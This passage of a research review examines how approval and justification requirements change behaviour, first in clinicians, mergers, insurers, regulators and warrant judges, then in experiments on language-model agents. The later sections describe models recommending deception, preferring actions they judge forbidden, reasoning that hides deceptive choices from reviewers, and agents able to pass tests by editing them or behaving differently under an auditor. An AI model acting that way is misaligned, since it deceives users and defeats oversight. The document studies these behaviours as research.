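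Peer comparison seemed to work better, with a statistically significant odds ratio of 0.60, but the ratio was already 0.60 before the first emails went out, several months into the trial. Unless the clinicians changed in anticipation of the emails, the practices that received them probably prescribed fewer opioids from the start. Kraemer and colleagues couldn't check this because their data on earlier prescribing were incomplete or inaccurate. Differences in earlier prescribing could also have skewed the estimate for justification.

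Across all four groups, clinicians went ahead with the opioid 88% of the time after seeing the alert. By then they had already examined the patient and chosen a drug. A prompt could still have a larger effect if clinicians who expect it never start the order, but a count of cancelled orders would not include that effect.

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in 181 practices that should provide more evidence. The trial's software identifies patients at high risk of an opioid overdose. Some practices give usual care, while clinicians in others see either a warning about the risk or the warning and prompts. Three of the prompts ask clinicians to justify risky opioid orders, and another encourages them to prescribe naloxone, which reverses overdoses. The researchers will therefore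 need to analyze opioid orders separately from naloxone prescriptions to learn what effect the justifications had. They expect results by mid-2027.

The new prompt could encourage careless justifications. A clinician who types one won't see the prompt again for three months, but one who dismisses it will see it at the next visit where it applies. Clinicians who find the prompt annoying therefore have an incentive to type something, whether or not it makes sense.

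### Why clinicians cancelled their orders

The simplest explanation is that typing is a nuisance. A busy clinician may drop a prescription he cares little about because explaining it takes half a minute. This can't be the full explanation, since clinicians could leave the field blank and still prescribe. But Persell and colleagues expected saved effort to be part of the effect, and none of these trials separates it from the rest. Researchers could do so by asking some clinicians to copy out an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a justification.

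Clinicians may also have responded to the reminder. The antibiotic trials can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the justification, because the same prompt contained both. Educating the control group rules out only the possibility that the prompt worked by telling clinicians about guidelines they didn't know. The opioid trial does separate the two, but its estimate is too imprecise to settle the question. Reminders alone often work less well than hoped. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) describes reminders combined with other changes, such as reordered drug lists, to reduce the use of diabetes drugs in older patients. The combination improved adherence to guidelines by about 5 points in two pilot clinics but had no effect in the full trial.

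Concern for reputation is harder to isolate. Every clinician who wrote a justification expected colleagues to be able to read it, so the trials can't show whether a private note would have worked as well. The automatic sentence about a missing justification probably added to the pressure by making the omission look bad. In the opioid trial, the committees that oversaw the health systems' software asked the researchers to leave that sentence out. This might help explain the weaker result, but the drug, the patients and the control group also differed. A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to write private or visible reasons would show how much of the effect depends on having readers.

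Finally, some clinicians may have changed the diagnosis instead of the treatment. A clinician who records sinusitis instead of a cold can make the same antibiotic look appropriate, much as the parks manager can book a project as an emergency repair. Even adding sinusitis as a second diagnosis would remove the visit from the main trial's count of inappropriate prescribing. The measured rate of inappropriate prescribing could therefore fall even if patients received just as many antibiotics.

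Persell and colleagues looked for relabelling in the pilot and found no sign of it. The share of respiratory visits with a diagnosis that didn't call for antibiotics rose slightly, from 26.0% to 28.7%, whereas relabelling would have reduced it. This check combined clinicians who saw the justification prompt with those who didn't, so it could have missed a small shift among those who saw it. Clinicians who saw the prompt had 29% higher odds of prescribing an antibiotic for other respiratory diagnoses, such as a cough or pneumonia, than those who didn't. Relabelling would produce a difference in that direction, but chance could easily explain it too. Counting antibiotics across all respiratory diagnoses is a better check, because most relabelled visits would still be included. By that measure, the pilot found no reduction from the justification prompt (odds ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.80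 to 1.39).

Chilling is difficult to study with this prompt because the prompt appeared mainly for prescriptions that were probably bad, so almost every cancelled order counted as an improvement. A parks department's form, by contrast, applies to both sound and wasteful projects. In the pilot, a physician reviewed the records of patients who went home without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a bacterial infection. In eight cases (0.31%), an antibiotic might have helped at the first visit. None of these patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. These results are reassuring about serious harm, but eight cases are too few to show whether the prompt discouraged prescriptions that patients needed.

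## What changed when real approval rules were added or removed

Nobody could refuse a clinician's order in the antibiotic and opioid trials. Most real approval rules include a veto, but researchers can rarely assign such rules at random. Researchers can sometimes compare what people do before and after a rule changes, or compare people on either side of the threshold where it starts to apply.

Suppose the city raises the parks manager's spending limit from $10,000 to $25,000. The year before, he carried out four projects that cost between $10,000 and $25,000, and the director refused one. The year after, he carries out ten. Her refusals can explain about one of the six extra projects, so he had probably not been proposing the other five. But a good budget year could also explain some of the increase. If projects above $25,000, which still need her approval, went up by half, the four smaller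 projects would probably have become six anyway, and the new limit accounts for only four of the six extra projects. Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences.

Even then, some of the new $18,000 contracts may be ones he used to split into two $9,000 contracts. A careful researcher would check whether contracts just under the old limit became rarer.

### Mergers too small to report

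American companies that expected antitrust trouble used to merge quietly, hoping their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. Congress tried to end these "midnight mergers" in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, as Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* recounts. The Act requires companies to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission before a large deal, then wait before completing it. The agencies have to go to court to stop a deal, so this isn't quite an approval requirement. But a company that expects a court challenge has much the same reason to hold back as one that expects a refusal.

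An amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the reporting threshold for mergers from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used a difference-in-differences design to study the newly exempt deals. Investigations of these deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

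The extra deals can't mostly be ones the agencies would have blocked, because the agencies rarely blocked any. According to Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), companies usually restructure a challenged merger instead of abandoning it. Companies apparently held back a good number of deals, which is some of the best evidence outside the laboratory that proposers hold back what they expect to be rejected.

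Companies that don't have to notify anyone also avoid legal fees and delays, which could explain part of the rise. But mergers between companies that don't compete required the same paperwork. If avoiding it were the main reason for the rise, those mergers should have become more common too.

The design's main weakness is its comparison group. Wollmann notes that the deals that still needed notification include some enormous ones, and the market for enormous mergers may be a poor guide to what small companies would have done without the amendment. The recession that began in 2001 adds to the problem because it might have affected large and small deals differently. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* instead compares industries over two decades according to how exposed they were to the amendment. This reduces the problem of deal size, but industries with many small deals may also differ in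 other ways.

A rise in mergers between competitors also doesn't show that the additional mergers did any harm, as Stapp (2019) objected to Wollmann's study in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Later research on American dialysis clinics helps to answer the question. According to Microeconomic Insights, exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, while the agencies policed the reported ones effectively. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis is a favourable case for the rule, though, since patients need treatment near home and even a small merger can leave them with little choice.

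Share prices offer evidence from more industries. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* reports that when a company makes an acquisition too small to report, both it and its competitors earn higher returns than in reported mergers. A competitor wouldn't normally gain from a merger that only made its rival more efficient, but it would gain if the merger allowed prices to rise. (Investors might also be guessing that the competitor will be the next one to receive an offer.)

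Researchers can also look for avoidance by comparing deal sizes with the size limit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) explains that the Federal Trade Commission now raises the limit every year. If buyers trim their offers to stay under it, deals should cluster just below the limit and the cluster should move up each year, a pattern that chance or a preference for round numbers wouldn't produce.

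### Prescriptions that nobody asked an insurer to approve

When an American insurer requires prior authorization for a drug, it won't pay until the patient's doctor has filled in a form and the insurer has agreed. Because insurers approve most requests, some people conclude that the requirement hardly matters. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) tested this conclusion using 2007–2015 data on low-income patients in Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older people.

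Private companies run Medicare's drug plans, and each company decides which drugs to restrict. In New York in 2009, for example, low-income patients could choose from nine plans without paying a premium. Six covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those required authorization. If a patient's old plan closed or cost more than the subsidy covered, and he didn't pick another, Medicare assigned him to a plan at random. About 91% of patients stayed in the plan they were given. The researchers could therefore compare use of the same drug, in the same region and year, between similar patients whose doctors did and didn't have to ask permission. These patients paid almost nothing for any covered drug, so price differences don't distort the comparison.

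Prior authorization reduced the share of patients who took a restricted drug by 26.9%. It is hard to tell how much of this drop came from requests that doctors never filed, because the researchers had data on filled prescriptions but not on requests. To estimate the paperwork burden, they assumed that insurers refuse 4% of requests. Estimates from earlier studies, none of which closely matched their setting, ranged from 1.5% to 15%.

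Based on these rates, roughly 73 of every 100 patients who would take a drug without prior authorization still get it when authorization is required. The table breaks down the other 27.

| If insurers refuse | Requests filed | Refused | Never requested | Share of the drop from requests never filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of requests | 74 | 1 | 26 | 96% |
| 4% | 76 | 3 | 24 | 89% |
| 7.5% | 79 | 6 | 21 | 78% |
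| 15% | 86 | 13 | 14 | 52% |

At the researchers' preferred refusal rate, nearly nine-tenths of the drop comes from requests that doctors never filed, and even at the highest rate the share is about half. Refusals would explain the whole drop only if insurers refused 27% of requests. The calculation treats every refusal as final, so if doctors sometimes succeed on a second attempt, unfiled requests account for an even larger share.

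When an approval rule keeps a patient from getting a drug, the doctor often probably hasn't reconsidered whether the patient needs it. In one survey that the researchers cite, doctors started only 17% of approval requests when they wrote the prescription. The other 83% began after a pharmacy had been unable to fill it. Brot and colleagues suspect that some patients go home at that point and never contact the doctor again, so the doctor may not know that they went without the drug.

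The effect was large relative to the cost of submitting a request, which the researchers put at about $22, with the doctor bearing $18.53 and the insurer the rest. They estimate that charging the patient an extra $441 per prescription would have deterred as much use, though they give $280 in another passage. Part of the explanation may be that the doctor does the paperwork while the patient gets the benefit. A parks manager might likewise give up sooner on a project that only the neighbours want.

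The main weakness is that nobody observed the requests, so the split between refused and unfiled ones depends on refusal rates taken from other data. The estimate of the total drop is much more reliable, but it could be too low. A doctor who can't remember which plans restrict a drug may stop prescribing it to all patients, whatever their plan, and a comparison between plans would not capture that.

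### White House review of regulations

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews federal agencies' most significant draft regulations before they can take effect. An agency that expects OIRA to object might write fewer rules or find a way around the review. *OIRA Avoidance* (2011), a note in the Harvard Law Review, observes that courts let agencies choose the form of their actions almost freely, and that OIRA's review gives them a reason to choose something other than a formal regulation. The note also calls it plausible that agencies would split one rule into several, as the parks manager does with his contracts.

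In *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance" in the Agencies?*, Acs and Cameron (2013) looked for both responses in data from 1995 to 2010. They modeled how many rules each agency produces, using the Unified Agenda, a regular government list of the rules agencies are working on. If heavy review has a chilling effect, the agencies that OIRA targets should produce fewer rules than the model would otherwise predict. If it leads to avoidance, they should produce fewer large rules and more small ones.

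Acs and Cameron found little support for a strong effect of either kind. They did find some evidence that the Bush administration reduced the number of rules of lesser economic significance, but this seemed to result from its appointments to the agencies. They concluded that their findings raise questions about how effectively presidents can control regulation.

The result for appointments fits Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which a veto changes nothing if the proposer already wants something the reviewer would accept. A president who appoints an opponent of regulation to run an agency changes what the agency wants to propose, leaving few proposals for review to discourage.

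The study's main weakness is that OIRA doesn't choose at random which agencies to review heavily. It presumably focuses most on agencies that write many expensive rules. Such an agency could hold back a fifth of its ideas and still look unusually productive, which would hide a real chilling effect. An agency can also weaken a rule without dropping it. A count of rules wouldn't show this, and the Yackees' test of ossification has the same limitation. The study is therefore better evidence against a collapse in rulemaking than against smaller changes in what agencies propose.

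### Three minutes for a search warrant

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed 33,465 search warrant applications that more than 3,200 Utah police officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved over 93% on the first attempt and 98% in the end. Officers applied through an electronic system that records when a judge opens an application and when she decides. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

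An average adult reads nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, or about 700 words in three minutes. Judges probably read familiar legal documents faster, but after accounting for the applications' length and complexity, the researchers still concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the ones they approved. Reviews were already this fast in a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and colleagues, who observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

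Clarke defended the surveillance court by arguing that applicants filter their own requests. That is more plausible for search warrants than for many other approvals, because the standard, probable cause, is fairly low, applications are short and formulaic, and officers sometimes ask a prosecutor to review one first. Judges told the researchers that some types of warrant, such as those for drunk driving, need less analysis, so a judge could reasonably approve a routine one in a minute.

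But careful applications can't easily explain the differences between judges. In some cases, a judge was 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than a colleague in the same district. If nearly every application were clearly sound, it shouldn't matter much who read it. Unless the stricter judges are objecting to details that officers can easily fix, or work shifts with harder cases, a fair number of applications must be open to dispute. De Figueiredo and colleagues also read a random sample of approved warrants and found several with serious faults, including some that were unconstitutionally vague. These show that bad applications get through, though not that most approvals are careless.

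The study's main weakness for this question is that no rule changed in the comparison, so it can't show how many searches officers decided not to request. The court database includes only approved applications, so the researchers also couldn't read those that judges refused or officers withdrew, or check whether the refused ones were any worse. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

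Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. Experienced judges could review a random sample of approved applications, with plenty of time and without knowing the original decision. If officers filter their own requests, these judges should approve nearly all of the applications. The searches should also usually find what the officers said they would, including those approved in under a minute. Neither test would prove that the original judges read carefully. To test that, someone would have to slip in applications with an obvious defect, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and make sure that no search took place if a judge approved one.

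Researchers could use judges' shifts to measure the withheld applications. Officers in the same district get a strict judge at some times and a lenient one at others. If officers hold back applications they expect to be refused, they should submit fewer and stronger applications when the strict judge is on duty. Researchers would also need to check whether the missing applications reappeared on the next shift, which would mean that officers were waiting for a different judge rather than giving up on weak searches.

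Utah also added an approval requirement during the study. A law enacted in March 2019 made police get a warrant before asking email providers, phone companies, search engines and social media companies for information about people. The companies' records, unlike warrant records, could show how many requests police made before they needed a warrant.

### What the missing proposals were worth

Prior authorization provides the most useful evidence on chilling, because some patients who don't get the restricted drug can take a different one. About half of the deterred patients took a different drug. The other half took no drug of that type, which is more worrying. If the insurer only wanted them to try a cheaper drug first, the requirement failed with these patients.

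Reassuringly, prior authorization had a smaller effect on types of drug that the researchers expected to be especially beneficial, such as antidepressants and heart drugs. When patients with five or more chronic conditions gave up a restricted drug, 79% of that use moved to another drug, compared with 38% for patients with no chronic conditions. But use fell more among non-white patients than among white ones, and it is hard to see why their prescriptions would be less valuable. Their doctors may have less time or willingness to fill in forms.

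Brot and colleagues also compared the savings from prior authorization with the value of the drugs patients went without. Prior authorization saved about $96 per patient a year on drugs and cost about $10 in paperwork, for a net saving of $86. The researchers estimated what patients would have paid for the forgone drugs from how other patients' use changed when their prices fell. The loss was worth about $56 per patient a year if the requirement deterred the patients who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if it deterred patients at random. The case for prior authorization therefore depends on which patients the requirement deters, which the researchers couldn't observe.

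The effect on health was also uncertain. The best estimate is that patients whose drugs all required authorization were 3% less likely to die that year, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 14% rise in the risk of death.

The effect of an approval requirement may depend a good deal on who has to deal with the paperwork. Brot and colleagues note that hurdles for people who apply for public benefits have tended to screen out those with the most to gain, but several studies found that hurdles for doctors and other providers did more good than harm. A provider can at least judge which patients need a treatment most. An approval requirement should therefore chill proposals less when the proposer understands and cares about the value of what he would be giving up.

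Scientists are often said to censor themselves by proposing safe research that they think funders will approve. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu ran Fast Grants, a program that quickly funded research on COVID-19, and asked recipients about their usual funding. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing money without constraints, and more than 55% said they spent over a quarter of their working time on grant applications. Collison, Cowen and Hsu (2021) conclude that the funding system makes scientists conservative, not their own preferences. Cowen adds in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that 64% of recipients said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant.

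The 78% figure comes from a poll of only 81 recipients, all of whom had accepted money from the people polling them. They had also sought out a program that promised to be faster than the usual funders, so scientists content with ordinary grants were probably under-represented. Saying they would change "a lot" took no effort, and money without constraints would remove spending rules as well as the need to please reviewers. The answers also don't show that the new research would be better. The survey is decent evidence that many of these scientists felt constrained, but weak evidence about how much good research grant approval prevents.

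In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) randomly varied the terms of a hypothetical grant in a nationally representative survey of academic researchers. A longer grant, which would mean going back to a funder less often, made researchers more willing to take risks only if they already had tenure. Those without tenure still faced a decision about their jobs, however long the grant lasted.

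## Experiments that make language models justify an action first

If writing a justification changes what the language models in the following experiments do, the cause is probably the writing itself, because writing takes them seconds and nobody told them that a person would read their reasons. A clinician who cancelled an antibiotic order when asked for a reason, by contrast, may have disliked the typing or worried about what colleagues would read.

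A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, computing each one from all the text so far. Software turns a model into an agent by giving it a user's request and a list of tools, such as a function that looks up a bank balance. When the model writes a tool call in the right format, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

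A justification is text that the model writes before the call, and it can change the action because the model computes the call partly from that text. But the model also computes internal values called activations as it reads the request, and these may largely settle the action before it writes any reasons. The justification would then describe the choice without affecting it.

### Justifying a list of tool calls

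A banking agent needs only one tool to look up a customer's checking balance. It may also fetch her transactions and card details, which exposes private data unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues built OverAct to measure this behavior. It has 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools in each. Each request has a minimal set, the fewest tools that satisfy its literal words. Two annotators worked out these sets for 240 requests, and the researchers reworded those requests to produce the rest.

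The main measure is the ratio of tools called to tools needed. All seven models called too many tools on average, with ratios from 1.18 to 2.39. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones, although both versions of a request needed the same tools.

The standard is strict enough that the minimal set for "Give me an update on my finances" contains only the checking balance, though many customers would want their savings balance too. But when people judged 340 of the extra calls, they considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. Even for vague requests, they considered 64% unwanted.

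Zhang and colleagues then tested whether justification helps, using four of the models and only the less specific requests. The last column of the table shows unneeded calls, calculated as the first column of figures minus the second. For example, a model that makes 2.28 calls per needed tool, of which 0.94 are needed, makes 1.34 unneeded calls.

| What the model had to do before acting | Tools called per tool needed | Needed tools called, per tool needed | Unneeded calls per tool needed |
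|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.28 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| Justify its planned calls | 2.42 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
| Remove unneeded calls | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Justify, then remove | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Justification alone increased unneeded calls by about 9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models treated their reasons as permission to act. Unneeded calls also exposed 8% to 22% more personal data in three of the four models, and 2% less in the other.

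The removal step cut unneeded calls by 38%, but the models also omitted more of the tools they needed (9%, up from 6%). Adding justifications to the removal step raised this to 11% and barely reduced unneeded calls any further. With removal alone, the models lost roughly one needed call for every 17 unneeded ones they avoided. The justifications then avoided only about two more unneeded calls for each additional needed one lost. (These trade-offs are rough, because they come from small differences between rounded figures.)

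The appendix shows that the models were justifying calls they had already planned. The full prompt has the model list the tools it plans to call and why each is necessary, then find words in the request that justify each call, and finally remove any call it can't justify. The justification-only version presumably left out the last step.

The models also found justifications easily. When a user asked for the latest on her social media, Kimi-K2.7-Code planned five calls and dropped only one. It kept the call for account settings, reasoning that "my social media" includes them. A model can justify nearly any call when the request is this vague, whereas judges say that some opinions "won't write", meaning that the reasoning fails when they try to put it on paper.

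Another possible explanation is that listing tools leads a model to consider more tools. DeepSeek-v3, which already called few tools, had a 24% higher ratio under the full prompt, even with the removal step, and called more of the tools it needed. But a control condition counts against this explanation for the other models. When models listed their tools with generic explanations and then called them all, the ratio was 2.69, compared with 2.77 without the list, a difference that chance could easily explain. If listing doesn't increase the number of calls, searching the request for supporting words might. The control used a broader set of runs than the main comparison, so this evidence is only suggestive.

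Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why agents call too many tools suggests why a reason is such a weak test. Let p be the probability that the user needs a tool, m the cost of missing a needed tool and u the cost of an unneeded call. Calling the tool is worthwhile when

p > u / (m + u)

If missing a needed tool is nine times as bad as making an unneeded call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. The agent can nearly always find a reason to call such a tool, so asking for one won't exclude it. Telling the agent to remove calls that the user's words don't support sets a higher standard. The researchers use the formula to interpret the results, and they haven't shown that models compute anything like it.

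A higher standard also lowers the ratio without written reasons. A single sentence telling models to call only strictly required tools cut the ratio by 24%, nearly as much as the 26% from the full procedure. Across all seven models and all requests, restating what the user wanted before acting left the ratio at 1.74, compared with 1.72 without any such step. Telling models to access the minimum necessary data reduced it to 1.18, although they then called only 86% of the tools they needed. A parks department might likewise get more from asking a manager which purchases he would drop than from asking him to defend each one.

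### Reasoning before an honest or deceptive choice

Reasoning improved models' choices in an experiment on moral dilemmas. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models situations in which honesty would leave the user worse off. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend honesty or deception. In one condition it answered immediately, and in the others it first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length.

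When models answered immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and somewhat less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning before answering made them more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. The main tests used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, also recommended honesty more often when it reasoned first, but the amount of reasoning made little difference.

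To test whether the content of the models' reasoning explained their honesty, Yuan and colleagues had another model read Gemma 27B's reasoning, cut off just before it revealed a decision, and predict the recommendation. Half of the samples led to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones. The predictions were correct for about 97% of the honest recommendations but only about 53% of the deceptive ones.

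Raters guessed "deceptive" for 53% of the deceptive samples, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance. That is a little misleading, because the raters guessed "deceptive" for only 3% of the honest samples, so that guess was right about 95% of the time. The reasoning therefore revealed about half of the deceptive recommendations but gave the raters no clear sign of the rest. Much of it reads like a balanced list of pros and cons, and a reviewer who saw only that would have little warning of a deceptive recommendation.

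The asymmetry was weaker when the researchers repeated the test with three models. They gave the raters the first 1,000 words of each sample, which sometimes included the decision. The raters identified 93% to 99% of the honest recommendations and 70% to 81% of the deceptive ones.

Since the content of the reasoning didn't fully explain the improvement, Yuan and colleagues tested how stable the answers were by rewording the dilemmas, having the models reason again and adding random noise to the activations. Each change turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers picture honest answers as a large region among the model's possible internal states and deceptive answers as smaller, scattered regions. Reasoning moves the model through these states, so it tends to end up in the large region whatever arguments it writes. In many of the cases where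 reasoning changed the answer, the instruction to reason had already changed it before the model wrote anything.

Simple arithmetic could explain some of this. If a model picks the honest answer at random 80% of the time, repeating the question will flip 80% of its deceptive answers but only 20% of its honest ones, without any special arrangement of internal states. In a more direct test, researchers moved gradually from the internal state behind one answer to the state behind another answer of the same kind. In Gemma 12B, all 192 paths between honest answers kept the same answer throughout, compared with 161 of 192 paths between deceptive answers. In Qwen 4B, every path of both kinds kept the same answer, and a modest difference appeared only when the researchers added noise. The account is plausible, but these results are mixed evidence for it.

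Yuan and colleagues contrast the models with people, who tend to be more honest when they have to answer quickly. They cite experiments on deception games by Valerio Capraro and colleagues. But a player in such a game can gain by lying, whereas a model loses nothing by telling someone else to give up a raise. Yuan and colleagues concede that they measured what models recommend, which may differ from what the models would do under pressure. A fairer comparison would ask people to advise a stranger, either immediately or after some thought.

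### Judging that an action is forbidden and still preferring it

A model can also correctly judge that an action breaks a rule and still prefer to take it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters in a simulated workspace. In each scenario, a stated policy ruled out an action that was otherwise possible. The researchers asked each model in one prompt whether to allow or block the action, and in another what to do next. Qwen judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of 60 test scenarios, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

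When the models chose an action, a simple classifier could still use their activations to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones fairly well, so the relevant information hadn't simply been lost. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether the judgment controls the action. They altered the activations in a way that pushed the model's judgment towards "block" and measured how much its preference for the forbidden action fell. They compared this with an alteration designed to change the action directly. At the standard strength, pushing the judgment had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the action as the direct alteration.

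The result was similar when the judgment and the action came one after the other in the same text. The researchers pushed the activations behind the verdict towards "block" but kept the written verdict, "BLOCK", unchanged. The model's preference among actions then changed no more reliably than after a random push.

The exception came when the written verdict itself changed. The researchers paired scenarios in which the policy permitted the action with matched ones in which it didn't, swapped the activations behind the verdict between them, and then gave the model the resulting verdict. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps flipped the verdict, and the preferred action shifted strongly in the same direction, while in the other 110 it hardly changed. The verdict flipped only once in Qwen and never in Gemma, so this evidence comes from a few cases in one model.

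A simpler test gave a similar result in all three models. When the researchers wrote the verdict into the prompt themselves, "BLOCK" made the models much less inclined towards the forbidden action than "ALLOW" did. The written verdict seems to matter far more than how strongly the model leaned towards that verdict internally.

This might help explain why the removal step worked in OverAct. The step required the model to write a verdict on each planned call, and in the published examples the model marks each call as justified or removed. If the model only had to write a justification, nothing in the step would rule a call out. This explanation is speculative, because Chen and colleagues scored preferences among fixed options and didn't let the agents carry out tasks.

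### Signs of a choice before the reasoning starts

Researchers can test whether a model's reasons come after its choice by examining its activations before it writes any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this in *Catching rationalization in the act* with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one answer, and called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. They analyzed only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, so the model seemed to have reached the answer without it.

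They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict motivated reasoning before the model wrote anything. Given one motivated case and one other case, the probe picked the motivated one 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a narrower comparison, a probe applied before any reasoning was written did about as well as a separate language model that read all of it, so in these cases the written reasoning added little to what the probe could already detect.

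For the hint most relevant to approval forms, the researchers made it look as if the model had already given an answer, then asked it to explain its reasoning and answer again. This hint was the most effective, producing more motivated reasoning than an expert's suggestion or a hidden label did. Asking a model to explain a position it seems to have taken can evidently lead it to defend that position, but the model might simply have treated the earlier answer as a suggestion.

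Similar results exist for tool calls. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it produced any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the decision the other way, it flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often rationalized the new decision in its subsequent reasoning instead of resisting it. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone because it shows that changing the early signal could change the action.

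A probe that can predict a model's answer may be detecting the words the model is about to write rather than a settled choice. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probes applied just before a model mentioned a possible answer usually recovered that answer much better than the model's final one, although one test gave the opposite result.

Some models do seem to decide while they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that had to decide whether to intervene. Before the model began to reason, a probe ranked 66% of pairs correctly, hardly more than the 63% a classifier managed from the text alone. The decision became much easier to predict only near the end of the reasoning. In a version that answered directly, the probe was nearly perfect from the start. The order of the text therefore doesn't show whether the model chose before or after it reasoned, and the answer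 probably varies between models and tasks.

### Weighing options or defending a plan

Writing before acting made models call more unneeded tools in OverAct but give more honest advice in *Think Before You Lie*. These results seem to conflict, but weighing options before choosing may have a different effect from defending a plan already made, though neither study tested this. In *Think Before You Lie*, models saw both options in a dilemma and reasoned before stating a choice, while in OverAct they listed their calls and then found reasons for them.

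This resembles the difference between pre-decisional and post-decisional accountability in people. Tetlock's participants became defensive once they had taken a position, and the models that had to explain an answer they seemed to have already given fit the same pattern.

But reasoning first doesn't always help. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) required models in 18 kinds of test environment to reason about whether a tool was necessary before they acted. This gave only limited control over unnecessary calls and lowered accuracy disproportionately on hard tasks. A method based on probing the models' activations cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. This suggests that the timing of the reasoning isn't all that matters.

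Reasoning might instead push a model further towards what it already tends to do. The models in the dilemmas usually favoured honesty from the start, and those in OverAct usually fetched too much. Yuan and colleagues' account could explain both results if calling extra tools is the more stable choice for a model that is trying to be helpful. In that case, the order in which the model chose and justified its plan would matter little, and the resemblance to people would be a coincidence.

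The two tasks also differ in how much they force a comparison. A model can't recommend both honesty and deception, so a reason for one is a reason against the other, but making an extra tool call doesn't rule out the others, so the model can justify each call separately. Similarly, a parks manager who must choose between drains and a playground has to compare them, while one with no budget limit can find a good reason for all six items on a list.

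An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models the same requests with different instructions. One group would argue for and against each tool before choosing any, and another would list its calls and then defend them. Neither group would have a step for removing calls. If weighing options and defending choices have different effects, the first group should make fewer unneeded calls than models that write no reasoning, and the second should make more. If reasoning only strengthens existing tendencies, both groups should make more. The experiment should include large, recent models, because most of the evidence about activations comes from models that are small by current standards (4 to 32 billion parameters).

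An experiment should also vary whether the model expects a reader, since Judge Wald credited critical readers with much of the discipline that writing imposes. The models in these experiments had no human audience, so a weak effect from writing alone doesn't show that a reviewer would also have a weak effect.

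## How AI agents behave when a reviewer is present

Telling an AI agent about a reviewer could change what it does, even if it loses nothing when the reviewer rejects a proposal. A language model has nothing to lose as obvious as the reputation of a judge who expects critical readers. But its training text describes many people who behave differently when someone is watching, and developers often train models further on human ratings.

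### Agents told about an auditor

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* reports a fairly direct test of how a reviewer's presence affects agents. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed their team chat doubled the share that posted about their own tasks. The experiment used 1,260 agents, built on seven models, in teams of three with a scripted teammate. Each agent had to write a short function that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. For example, one task asked for the ordinary leap-year rule, but a test expected 1900 to be a leap year. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, which meant editing the test or writing code that gave the wrong answer for that one input. All agents were told not to discuss their tasks, and half of the teams also received the notice about the auditor.

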